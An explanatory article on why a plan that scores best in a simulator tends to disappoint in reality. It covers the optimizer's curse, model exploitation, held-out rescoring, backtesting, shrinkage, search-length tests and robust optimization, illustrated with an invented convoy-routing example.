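# How AI planners should convey model uncertainty when recommending high-stakes plans

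## Why the best plan in a simulator disappoints in the world

An AI planner searches among possible plans and recommends one to a person who has to decide. It can seldom try the plans out first. A hospital, for example, cannot give one patient every treatment in turn. So the planner scores each plan in a simulator, which here means any model that predicts a plan's results. Engineers write some simulators by hand, from equations for traffic or disease, and fit others to past records.

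"Model" and "planning" have broad definitions in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how a system can learn to act from rewards. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines a model as anything that can be used to predict how the environment responds to actions, and planning as any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, which makes it a plan that reacts to events. Large learned simulators, often called world models, now attract billions of dollars in investment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (2026), and policymakers have hardly started to consider what they mean for national security.

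A planner usually reports a recommended plan's score in the simulator. That score tends to be too high, and a harder search tends to push it higher. Part of the excess is statistical and would appear even if the simulator had no systematic errors. The rest comes from systematic errors that happen to raise a plan's score. Robust optimization, pessimism and quantilization are methods for choosing more cautiously, and each addresses one or both of these problems.

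In this invented example, a convoy must carry supplies by one of four routes. A simulator predicts how many pallets will arrive on time by each route under three different conditions. The last column gives the number of past trips recorded on each route.

| Route | Normal conditions | Flood | Fuel shortage | Past trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 80 | 70 | 72 | 400 |
| Rail | 84 | 60 | 78 | 100 |
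| River | 88 | 74 | 68 | 16 |
| Mountain pass | 95 | 10 | 80 | 4 |

A planner that maximizes the score under normal conditions picks the mountain pass. But that score is based on fewer trips than any other route's, and the pass has by far the worst result in a flood. A recommendation of "mountain pass, 95 pallets" omits both facts.

### Three kinds of doubt about a score

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of doubt one might have about a figure like the 95: risk, ambiguity and misspecification.

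Risk concerns chance events whose probabilities the simulator already contains. If trucks break down at a known rate, for example, the simulator draws breakdowns at that rate over many runs and averages 95 pallets, though the result on any given day remains uncertain. Floods could be part of the risk too, if someone supplied a probability for them. With a one-in-ten chance of flood and normal conditions otherwise, the pass would average 86.5 pallets and the river 86.6, so even a modest flood risk puts the river ahead, which a planner that looks only at the normal-conditions column would miss.

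Ambiguity is doubt about which of several models is right, or about the value of a parameter inside one. The breakdown rate on the pass is ambiguous because four trips provide very little evidence about it. More trips would narrow the range of plausible rates.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) defines misspecification as the case where the truth lies outside the whole set of models under consideration. Suppose the simulator moves each truck independently, but the real pass is a single lane for most of its length, so one stalled truck stops everything behind it. Changing the breakdown rate won't fix this, because the simulator has no mechanism for one truck to block another. A decision-maker who faces misspecification can't trust that the set contains an adequate model, as they could if they faced only ambiguity.

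*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) classes doubt that comes from a limited sample as statistical, since in the ideal case it vanishes as data accumulate, and doubt that comes from a biased model as systematic, since it persists until somebody corrects the assumptions. Both are kinds of model uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the simulator itself is right, and both are separate from risk. An error bar that a planner computes from repeated runs of one simulator covers only risk, so it can be very narrow even when the estimate is wrong.

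### The optimizer's curse

Part of the problem is statistical and arises even when the model is correctly specified. The option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their main examples and adds a short proof.

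Each option has a true value, which Smith and Winkler take to be the expected value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. The actual analysis yields an estimate, which is unbiased if repeating the analysis many times would give estimates that average out to the option's true value. With unbiased estimates, somebody who chose the coast road before seeing any of them would face no disappointment on average, but picking the option with the best estimate does lead to disappointment on average.

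Write v for true value and e for estimate. Let b be the option that is truly best, and c the option with the highest estimate, which the planner chooses. Then

e(c) − v(c) ≥ e(c) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b).

The first inequality holds because b is truly the best option, so v(b) is at least as large as v(c). The second holds because c has the top estimate, so e(c) is at least as large as e(b). The right-hand expression is the error in the estimate of a single fixed option, so it averages zero over many repetitions of the analysis, because the estimates are unbiased. The left-hand expression, the chosen plan's estimated value minus its true value, is never smaller than the right-hand one, so its average can't be negative. That average is zero only if the best option always gets the top estimate, which would require estimates so accurate that errors never affect the choice.

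Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates of their values are independent and normally distributed, with a standard error (the typical size of an estimate's error) of 1. The highest estimate falls below zero only when all three do, which happens one time in eight. It averages 0.85, so a planner that picks the option with the highest estimate overstates its value by 0.85 on average.

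The highest estimate tends to move further into the upper tail as the planner compares more options. If F(x) is the chance that one estimate falls below x, the chance that all n estimates do is F(x) raised to the power n, which shrinks as n grows. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the average of the highest estimate, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which holds for n up to a hundred million.

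| Options searched | Average of the highest estimate, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The more plans a planner searches, the more it tends to overstate the value of the one it picks. Suppose that every plan it could find would really deliver 80 pallets, and that its scores have a standard error of 5. The best score would average about 88 pallets in a search over ten plans and about 96 in a search over a thousand, though either chosen plan would deliver 80. The overstatement grows more slowly as the search widens, but it keeps growing, and a modern planner may well score millions of plans.

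Smith and Winkler point out that the expected disappointment is greatest when the options have equal value. When the true values lie further apart, errors are less likely to change which option the planner picks, and the disappointment shrinks. A fault in their simulation made the figures they first published for this case too small, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. With three options whose true values are one standard error apart, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard errors (the original figure was 0.22). When the values are two standard errors apart, the planner picks the best option 92% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.21 standard errors.

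Errors shared across options also reduce the curse. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the planner chooses an option with too high an estimate 75% of the time. If the errors always match, this happens only half the time, and the average overstatement is zero. In the convoy case, a mistake about the total number of pallets at the depot would shift all four scores equally and give no route an advantage. For the same reason, a thousand small variations on one plan count as far fewer than a thousand independent draws, so the table above gives an upper range for such a search.

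Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in a working AI system. Their language models rewrote their own task instructions, four new versions at a time, scored each version on a small set of test questions, and kept the best one if it beat the version in use. The researchers also checked the results on 600 questions that played no part in the selection. With 16 test questions, which the system used again in every round, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on the held-out questions. With 256 it was 1 to 5 points higher. For a single round with fresh questions, their model gives the average overstatement as

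(share of the spread in scores that is noise) × (spread in scores) × κ,

where κ is the average highest value among K standard normal draws, 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. The real advantage of the winner over the average candidate follows the same formula, with the share that is not noise in place of the share that is. Under these assumptions a wider search buys real improvement and overstatement in a fixed proportion, and the quality of the evaluation sets the proportion. With 16 questions it was poor: the winner's real lead over the other candidates was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting.

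Picking the top-scoring option can be sensible even when its score is too high. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the optimizer may be deciding well, and that the fault lies in a naive estimate of what those decisions are worth. If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else is known about the options, the highest is still the best bet. Gelman also describes a version of the curse that applies to policies. On each branch of a decision tree, the analyst picks the action with the higher estimated payoff, then averages these payoffs over the branches to value the whole tree. Each pick adds some overstatement, so the tree's estimated value is too high. A convoy policy that chooses a road at each junction according to the weather is a decision tree of this kind.

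Estimates are rarely all equally noisy, however, and unequal noise makes the choice itself worse. If trips vary about as much on one route as on another, the standard error of a route's average falls with the square root of the number of trips, so the error for the pass, with 4 trips, is ten times that for the coast road, with 400. If all four routes were truly equal and the estimates for three of them were nearly exact, the fourth would rank first about half the time, whenever its error was positive. It would rank first only a quarter of the time if all four estimates were equally noisy. Choosing the highest score therefore tends to favor the least-studied option. Smith and Winkler's remedy was to pull each estimate toward a prior guess.

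### When the simulator itself is wrong

The estimates so far have been unbiased, but a misspecified simulator gives biased ones, and more data will not remove the bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with no noise. A treatment varies in strength from 0 to 1. Its true benefit rises linearly to a peak close to full strength, then drops steeply to zero. An analyst has unlimited, perfectly accurate data, spread evenly over all strengths, and fits a straight line through the origin.

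If the benefit peaks at 100 when strength is 0.99, the fitted line has a slope of 99.5 and a typical error of under 6 points over the whole range, so the model is good by the usual standards. But the optimizer picks full strength, where the line predicts 99.5 and the true benefit is zero. Checking against a second model fitted to fresh data does not help, because the second line is the same as the first. Bastani and colleagues concede that the sudden drop is artificial, but they needed it only because their example has a single dimension. Real plans vary in hundreds of ways, so there are far more places where a model that is accurate on average can be badly wrong.

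Bastani and colleagues built a synthetic version, at realistic scale, of the problem of placing arriving refugees in cities where they are likely to find work, and designed it so that no way of assigning people could beat random assignment. The usual procedure is to fit a model to past placements, optimize the assignments in that model, and then use a model again to estimate the gain. This procedure gave an estimated gain in employment of around 60%, when the true gain was zero. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%. The synthetic result does not prove that the real gains are illusory, and after seeing the critique, one of the teams behind those estimates established gains by a method that does not rely on a model's predictions. But judging a decision with the same kind of model used to choose it is common. Among 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that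 fitted a model and then optimized a decision in it, Bastani and colleagues found 53 that also judged the decision with a model of the same family, and 35 of those used the very same model.

### Model exploitation

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long complained of policies that "exploit" the errors of a learned simulator. The complaint had no exact definition that dealt with how plans rank until Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, supplied one. Take two models of how the world responds to actions, and let J(π) be the total reward to expect from policy π under the first and J′(π) the same under the second. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

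J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π).

A simulator can rank two policies in the opposite order from how they perform in the world. A planner that follows the simulator can then prefer the worse policy, an error called model exploitation.

The convoy table contains such reversals. Suppose the normal-conditions column is the simulator and the real world has a flood. The simulator ranks the pass above the coast road, 95 to 80, but in the flood the coast road is better, 70 to 10. In a fuel shortage, the pass is still the best route, with 80, so the planner's choice happens to be right. But the simulator ranks the river above rail, 88 to 84, and in the shortage rail is better, 78 to 68. Because the definition covers any two policies in the set, a simulator can be exploitable without misleading the planner on a particular day.

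When a planner picks the plan with the highest simulated score, it needs the simulator to rank the plans correctly, and the accuracy of the scores matters only through its effect on that ranking. A simulator that overestimated all four delivery routes by 20 pallets would be badly inaccurate but would never change which route the planner chose. A simulator that was exact for three routes and overestimated the fourth by 20 pallets would have a smaller average error but could do much more harm, because the planner might choose the fourth route when another was better.

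On a sufficiently rich set of policies, a simulator can avoid reversals only in two degenerate cases. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that any two models are exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset, unless one model is trivial, meaning it gives every policy in the set the same value, or the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies in the same order. Containing an open subset means here that policies may choose actions at random, with fixed probabilities, and that the set includes at least one policy whose probabilities can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

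The proof compares the two models' directions of steepest improvement at each policy. A model's direction is the small change in the probabilities that raises the policy's score under that model fastest. If the two directions differ, some change raises one score and lowers the other. Small steps from the policy in that direction and in the opposite one then lead to two policies that the models rank in opposite orders, which is a reversed pair. An open region can therefore lack reversed pairs only if the two directions agree at every point in it. Because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its probabilities, directions that agree throughout one small open region agree everywhere. The two models then order all policies identically, which is the equivalent case.

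The reversals affect good policies too. The theorem covers the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best, however small, and the set of policies that are nearly free of randomness. Restricting a planner to plans that score well in the simulator therefore does not protect against reversals.

The result applies only to worlds with finitely many states and actions. It shows that a reversed pair exists, but not that the pair is important, and the paper expresses doubt that small, rare reversals would be a serious safety concern. It also derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out reversals above a chosen size. When the planner chooses from a finite set of policies, the conditions under which a simulator can differ from the world without causing a reversal remain an open question. The four routes are such a set, so the theorem alone proves nothing about them, and one has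 to look at the numbers. The theorem does apply to a planner that can choose a road at every junction, with adjustable probabilities.

Model exploitation and the optimizer's curse are easy to confuse because in both, a search finds a plan whose score is too high. The optimizer's curse comes from selecting among estimates with random errors. It can occur even when the simulator's structure is correct, and it shrinks as the estimates become more precise. When all estimates are equally noisy, the chosen plan's value is overstated, but the choice is still sound. Model exploitation comes from a systematic error that gives the same plan the same undeserved score in every run. This error leads the planner to choose the wrong plan, and even unlimited data of the kind already used may not correct it.

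Both may contribute to the 95 for the mountain pass. The four recorded trips may have been lucky, in which case forty more would correct the estimate downward. Or all four may have been made by small convoys, which a single stalled truck could hardly delay. Forty more trips by small convoys would then only make the planner more confident in an estimate that is wrong for a large convoy.

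## Testing whether a plan depends on the simulator's errors

The mountain pass may have scored 95 because four trips happened to go well, or because the simulator ignores stalled trucks. Repeating the simulation cannot show which, because every run contains the same error. The planner needs evidence from outside the simulator it used to choose the plan. It can rescore the plan in a second simulator, compare earlier predictions with what then happened, check whether more search still improves real results, or measure how far several models disagree.

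### Rescoring the plan in a second simulator

Suppose again that every plan would really deliver 80 pallets and that the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5. In a search over 100 plans, the winner scores about 92.5 on average. The planner then scores the winner in a held-out simulator, one that played no part in the search. If the second simulator's errors are independent of the first's, its error on the winning plan is as likely to be negative as positive. Its score therefore averages 80, and the gap between the two scores averages 12.5, which is the whole overstatement.

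Rescoring a single plan gives a noisy result because the second simulator is also off by about 5 on any one plan. Averaging over the ten best plans reduces this noise. Their scores average about 89 in the first simulator and 80 in the second, and the second average has a standard error of 1.6.

Few pairs of simulators have independent errors, because their builders tend to use the same maps, records and equations. Suppose the two simulators share half of their error variance. On average, half of the winning plan's error of 12.5 pallets then comes from the shared part. The second simulator repeats that half, so it scores the plan at about 86. A planner that treats the resulting gap of about 6 pallets as the whole error misses another 6. For this test, a cruder simulator with different faults can be more useful than a better one that repeats the first one's mistakes.

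A second simulator fitted to the same four trips over the pass would reproduce any flukes in those trips. If it also moved each truck independently, it would miss the stalled truck too. The two straight lines in Bastani and colleagues' example agreed perfectly but were both wrong, and some clinical evaluations have likewise shared the error of the planner they were testing.

Engineers often randomize a simulator's physical parameters, such as friction or mass, and score each policy over many draws. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that the highest-scoring policy's score is too high on average, even when the errors in the parameters are unbiased. Rescoring the policy on new draws would show how much of the excess came from the particular draws the planner used. It cannot reveal a fault in the simulator's structure, because the new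 draws come from the same simulator.

The test has worked on an excavator. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) describes a policy that learned in one simulator to dig obstacles out of soil. The researchers then ran it in a second simulator that modeled soil more accurately, and on a real excavator. It succeeded in over 90% of trials in both. A version trained without the main random variations succeeded in less than 20%, as did a naive controller that scooped near the obstacle's estimated center. Results in the second simulator separated the good policy from the bad ones, as the real trials did, although the obstacles differed (logs and rocks in the simulator, I-shaped and L-shaped objects in the real trials).

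The planner can't use a second simulator to test a plan if it has already used that simulator to choose the plan. If it scores all 100 plans in both simulators and picks the one with the highest average, the errors in those averages have a standard deviation of about 3.5, and the chosen plan's average score is about 89. Averaging reduces the overstatement from 12.5 to 9, but the planner has no unused simulator left with which to detect it.

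### Comparing past predictions with outcomes

Backtesting compares a simulator's earlier predictions with what then happened. It can catch faults that every available simulator shares, because the outcomes come from the world. The predictions must use only information available at the time. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026), researchers trained a forecasting model on simulator runs under this restriction, then compared its forecasts with what the system went on to do. The system was following the policy in question, so they did not need the statistical corrections that a never-used policy would require.

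The main limit of backtesting is that it relies on past records, which contain outcomes only for plans that somebody carried out. The 400 trips on the coast road provide good evidence of the simulator's accuracy there but almost no evidence of its accuracy on the pass, though the simulator will still produce a figure for it. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) gives the example of a demand model, from which an analyst can derive customers' responses to order quantities that the firm never places under its current policy. Such figures rest on the model's assumptions, and nobody can check them against past records.

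A backtest should measure both how far off the simulator's scores are and how well it ranks plans. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, describes a correlation coefficient between policies' results in simulation and in reality. It calls a simulator with a low correlation problematic even if the policies do well in reality on average. When nobody can run a new policy, the survey suggests replaying recorded actions in the simulator and measuring how much the results differ from the recorded ones. For *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), researchers ran every policy from 20 starting positions for each robot task, both in a learned simulator and in reality. The two sets of scores correlated strongly, though the simulated scores were slightly higher.

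Such a correlation can be high just because some policies are good and others terrible, even if the simulator can't rank the best few. The most useful records are therefore the planner's own past recommendations, which were selected in the same way as the current plan. If the planner predicted an average of 90 pallets for its last 40 recommendations and an average of 82 were delivered, the shortfall of 8 includes the overstatement from every source. The same simulator might show no shortfall on trips that dispatchers planned by hand.

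### Correcting the score

A record of past errors also lets the planner correct a score. Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy known as shrinkage, which pulls each estimate toward a prior guess. Andrew Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* that a paper he published a year after Smith and Winkler's used the same kind of Bayesian analysis.

Let m be the average true value of plans of this kind, s the standard deviation of their true values, and e the standard deviation of the simulator's errors. If both follow normal distributions, and the errors are unbiased and independent of the true values, the best estimate of a plan's true value is

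m + w × (score − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²).

If true values average 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 5, then w is one half and a prediction of 95 becomes 87.5. The prediction is lowered because ordinary plans far outnumber excellent ones. A score of 95 could come from an excellent plan with no error or an ordinary plan with a large error, and the correction weights these possibilities by how common they are. The true value remains uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 around 87.5.

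When the prior is right, the planner doesn't need to correct further for the number of plans it searched. In a search over a thousand such plans, the top score would average about 103. The formula lowers that to about 91, which would be the winning plan's average true result.

Shrinkage can change which plan wins only if the errors are larger for some plans than for others. If they are equally large, it just lowers the winner's score. Suppose deliveries on every route vary from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 20. The error in each score is then 20 divided by the square root of the number of past trips. With the same prior as before (an average of 80 and a spread of 5), the four routes come out as follows.

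| Route | Score in normal conditions | Standard deviation of error | Weight on the score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 80 | 1 | 0.96 | 80.0 |
| Rail | 84 | 2 | 0.86 | 83.4 |
| River | 88 | 5 | 0.50 | 84.0 |
| Mountain pass | 95 | 10 | 0.20 | 83.0 |

The pass drops from first to third, and the river leads rail so narrowly that the choice between them is nearly even. These corrections account only for the small number of trips. They do not allow for stalled trucks, unless e comes from a backtest that included such failures.

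The result depends heavily on the prior. With an error spread of 5, the prediction of 95 becomes 82 if true values have a spread of 2, and 92 if they have a spread of 10. Anyone who favored the pass could raise its figure by assuming that routes differ a great deal. A defensible prior is based on the actual results of comparable plans, and somebody has to set it before seeing the scores. Finding comparable plans is hard, because results from coast roads and railways may be a poor guide to an unusual route through the mountains.

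Companies that run many experiments can use their records to estimate a good prior. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, study online experiments at Meta, where teams test product changes and launch the ones that do best. Their method estimates the prior from data and adjusts the amount of shrinkage to each experiment. It removed more bias than existing methods, and its uncertainty ranges were more reliable, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. In an earlier, shorter paper of the same title, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) caution that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so after selection. A planner advising on a rare evacuation would have few past cases to estimate a prior from.

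The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes picking the best option from estimating what the chosen option is worth. A method that picks well can still estimate badly, and people who have to justify a decision and set expectations need a good estimate too.

### Watching results as the search grows

Shrinkage with a single error spread assumes that the simulator is about as accurate on the winning plan as on the plans in the record. A long search can break that assumption by finding the plans on which the simulator is most wrong. One way to detect this is to carry out the best plan from each of several stages of the search. If predicted results keep improving while real results stall or get worse, the extra search is selecting for the simulator's errors.

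In 2026, several groups measured whether plans made with learned world models depended on the models' errors. They used simulated games and robots as the "real" world, so they could run many plans from identical starting points.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) compares the results of long searches to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized until a classifier gives a confident wrong answer. In the paper's Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door to reach a goal in another room. The planner draws 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, draws 300 more that resemble those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round, on 148 problems. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, and a 60-round search ended at 28%, while the plans' predicted results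 kept improving.

The test covered 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, so a long search does not always do harm. Developers can find out whether it does harm in their own system by running the test on about 50 problems.

On the Wall task, they also measured how much of one candidate plan's predicted advantage over another was real. The real share was 85% after 10 rounds but only 44% after 20, so by then the planner was selecting mostly on error. They traced the errors to a fault in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The world model learned both scales and still passed the usual accuracy check, and the planner found oversized actions that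 exploited the mismatch. Further training on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%.

Standard measures of how unusual the world model's predicted outcomes look were little better than chance at separating failing plans from successful ones, because the planner had optimized those predictions to look like success. Keeping actions within the range of the training data reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%, but the share stayed at 16% in a task where a robot arm moves a cube.

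In their remedy, the round-trip check, a small extra network learns from recorded data to infer which action leads from one state to the next. The planner applies this network to the states the world model predicts and penalizes plans whose stated actions do not match the inferred ones. A convoy plan would fail such a check if it allowed two hours of driving between two predicted positions that are four hours apart. These world models predict states five actions apart, so the network can infer only the sum of the five actions, and the check compares sums.

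With the check, success on Wall after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, and the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 10%. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time. It brought no significant gain for the six planners that lost few problems. It also tests only for inconsistency between actions and predicted movements. If a simulator left out stalled trucks, its predicted movements could still match the planned driving, and the plan would pass the check.

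*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a planner that improves a plan in small steps. The paper measured how far from its target a simulated four-legged robot actually ended up in 720 situations where it had to cross a maze.

| Search steps | Real distance from the target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

Nearly all the real gain came in the first ten steps. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between predicted and real distance grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

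Liu and colleagues then asked whether the same world model could still rank plans. In each of 300 situations they gave it eight plans from a long search and eight from recorded behavior. It picked the best of the searched plans 12% of the time, no better than chance, and the best of the recorded plans 27% of the time. A backtest on ordinary plans could therefore make the model look useful even though it could not reliably rank heavily optimized ones. The model did better when it was used mainly to choose among plans. In the full maze task, the original planner succeeded 68% of the time. Success rose to 79% when a second network, trained on recorded behavior, proposed the plans and the unchanged world model only selected among them. Adding five small improvement steps before the selection raised it to 89%.

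Not every study found that stronger search brings more optimism. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, compared planners that sample many action sequences with planners that use the world model's gradients, in two simulated navigation tasks. Younger had suspected that the gradient-based planners might exploit the model more. When planning 10 steps ahead, every planner overestimated its return by between 2.05 and 2.19, and at 30 steps by between 2.41 and 2.56. Much of this excess probably comes from how the model learned to value distant rewards, which deliberately favors the better outcomes in the data. The similar results count against the idea that one of these planners exploits the model more than the others. But all of them optimize, and the study included no unoptimized plans for comparison, so we can't tell from it how much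 of their shared excess comes from optimizing.

Failed plans can also help repair the simulator. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) examined a robot arm's failures in a cube-moving task and found that one world model predicted the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. They trained the world model further on the planner's attempts, including the failures, and then retrained the planner. Doing nothing succeeds 56% of the time in this task. Retraining raised success from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another. The second gain eliminated more than half of the remaining failures. The procedure reduced the planner's exploitation of model errors but did not eliminate it, and Sommer and Schilling could not predict when it would recur.

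Since nobody can send convoys over a pass to collect failures in this way, a held-out simulator can stand in for the real world, with the limits already described. The planner would save its best plan after comparing ten, a hundred and a thousand candidates, then rescore all three plans in the held-out simulator. If the scores rise with more candidates in the original simulator but not in the held-out one, the longer search has probably inflated the score without improving the plan.

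### Measuring disagreement among models

A planner can also train several models on the same data, with different random starting values, and treat a wide spread in their predictions as a warning. The predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce, so this test would probably flag the mountain pass.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) used disagreement between models to decide which parts of a world model to correct. A judge compares pairs of imagined sequences and picks the more physically realistic one. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, the original models predicted 87.6% of moves correctly. Accuracy rose to 93.2% after 1,600 judgments on sequences with randomly chosen starting points, and to 97.2% when the same number of judgments instead concentrated on places where the models disagreed, so disagreement was a good guide to where the errors were. A program with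 access to the true rules stood in for the human judge, and people would make more mistakes.

Agreement among models is much weaker evidence that a plan doesn't depend on their errors than disagreement is that it does. On the Wall task, Tian and colleagues penalized plans on which five models disagreed. This raised success from 39% to 61%, well short of the 76% that the round-trip check achieved. Models that learn from the same mislabeled positions can all make the same mistake about distance, which may explain part of the shortfall. Disagreement therefore measures ambiguity and can miss misspecification completely, as when five simulators all move trucks independently and so agree that the pass is fast.

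### How far ahead to plan

Small errors in a simulator accumulate over the course of a plan, so an accurate simulator can still rank long plans wrongly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formula for how far ahead a planner can look without risking a large reversal. Like the same paper's theorem on reversals, it covers only finite worlds. Its terms are:

- ε is the tolerated reversal. A reversal exceeds it if the simulator prefers one policy by more than ε while the world prefers the other by more than ε.
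- δ is the simulator's largest one-step error. For any situation and action, the simulator's probability for any set of next states is within δ of the true probability.
- The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. It is roughly the number of steps that matter.

If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε can occur as long as the effective horizon is at most

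H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a tolerated reversal of 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 gives a safe effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate lengthens the safe horizon only about ninefold.

The proof starts from a known limit on how far a one-step error of δ can shift a policy's value. Over an effective horizon of h steps, the shift is at most h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ). For h = 11 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. Suppose one policy is better than another by more than ε in the simulator but worse by more than ε in reality. The simulator's errors on the two policies' values must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error exceeds ε. Such a reversal is therefore impossible when the limit is ε or less.

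The formula's limit is often higher than the largest actual reversal. In two examples with an effective horizon of 10, the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula gave limits of 8.79 and 8.52. No formula that uses only ε and δ can guarantee a lower limit, because the reversal reaches this limit in some worlds.

Applying the formula requires a value for δ, which is hard to get. For a convoy policy that picks a road every hour, with an effective horizon of 48 hours, the simulator's one-step error would have to be below about 0.00045 to rule out reversals larger than 1. Ruling out one event of that probability missing from the simulator, with 95% confidence, would take about 6,600 uneventful trials of the same action in the same situation, and the pass has only four trips in all. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* points out that methods for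 moving policies from simulation to reality assume a known bound on the simulator's error, although a simulator may still be misspecified after calibration. A planner with two simulators can calculate δ between them exactly, but the resulting horizon limits only how far the simulators can contradict each other. Both may differ from the world by much more.

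## Robust optimization: plans that hold under a range of conditions, with cases from logistics

A planner that has found the figure of 95 for the mountain pass unreliable still has to recommend a route, and it may not know how likely a flood or a fuel shortage is. Robust optimization picks the plan that does best under the worst conditions in a stated set, called the uncertainty set. It needs no probabilities, but somebody has to decide which conditions belong in the set, and that decision largely determines the plan.

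### Max-min and minimax regret

Let U be the uncertainty set and J(x, u) the result of plan x under conditions u. The robust plan solves the max-min problem:

max over x of [min over u in U of J(x, u)].

When J is a cost, the planner minimizes the largest cost instead. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng, 2026) describes the problem as a game. The decision-maker chooses a plan, and then an adversary, who is only a mathematical device, sees the plan and chooses the worst conditions for it.

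An alternative rule, minimax regret, picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret under given conditions is the gap between its result and the best result any plan would have had under those conditions. In the convoy example, the planner measures each route's regret against best results of 95 in normal conditions, 74 in a flood and 80 in a fuel shortage.

| Route | Worst result | Regret, normal conditions | Regret, flood | Regret, fuel shortage | Largest regret |
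|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 70 | 15 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Rail | 60 | 11 | 14 | 2 | 14 |
| River | 68 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Mountain pass | 10 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 64 |

Max-min favors the coast road, and minimax regret favors the river. Max-min compares the routes by their worst cases, which are 70 pallets delivered by the coast road in a flood and 68 by the river in a fuel shortage. The river's lead of 8 pallets in normal conditions does not affect this comparison, because normal conditions are not the worst case for either route. Minimax regret does take normal conditions into account, and in those the coast road delivers 15 pallets fewer than the best route. Max-min is the natural rule if a hospital at the far end needs 70 pallets to stay open. The case for minimax regret is stronger if there is no such minimum and the aim is to avoid falling far short of what was possible.

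Regret depends even on options nobody would choose. Without the mountain pass, the largest regret is 8 for the coast road and 10 for the river, so the choice switches to the coast road. With the pass included, the river is chosen only because the pass scores above 92 in normal conditions. That score is the least reliable in the table, and shrinkage cut it from 95 to 83.0 in the previous section. When all four normal-conditions scores are corrected the same way, the coast road's largest regret is 8 and the river's is still 12. Under minimax regret, a plan's inflated score can therefore change the choice even when the planner rejects that plan.

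Max-min can also produce inflated scores, because the planner still picks the highest of many estimates. An uncertainty set can include rival simulators as well as conditions, so a planner with two simulators can score each plan by the lower of its two results. In the earlier search over 100 equally good plans, this would cut the average overstatement of the winner's score from 12.5 pallets to about 7, compared with 9 if the planner averaged the two results.

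Minimax regret also has uses in retail. When a product sells out, the sales record no longer shows how much customers would have bought, and many levels of demand fit the same record. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026) applies minimax regret to this problem.

### Intervals and ellipsoids

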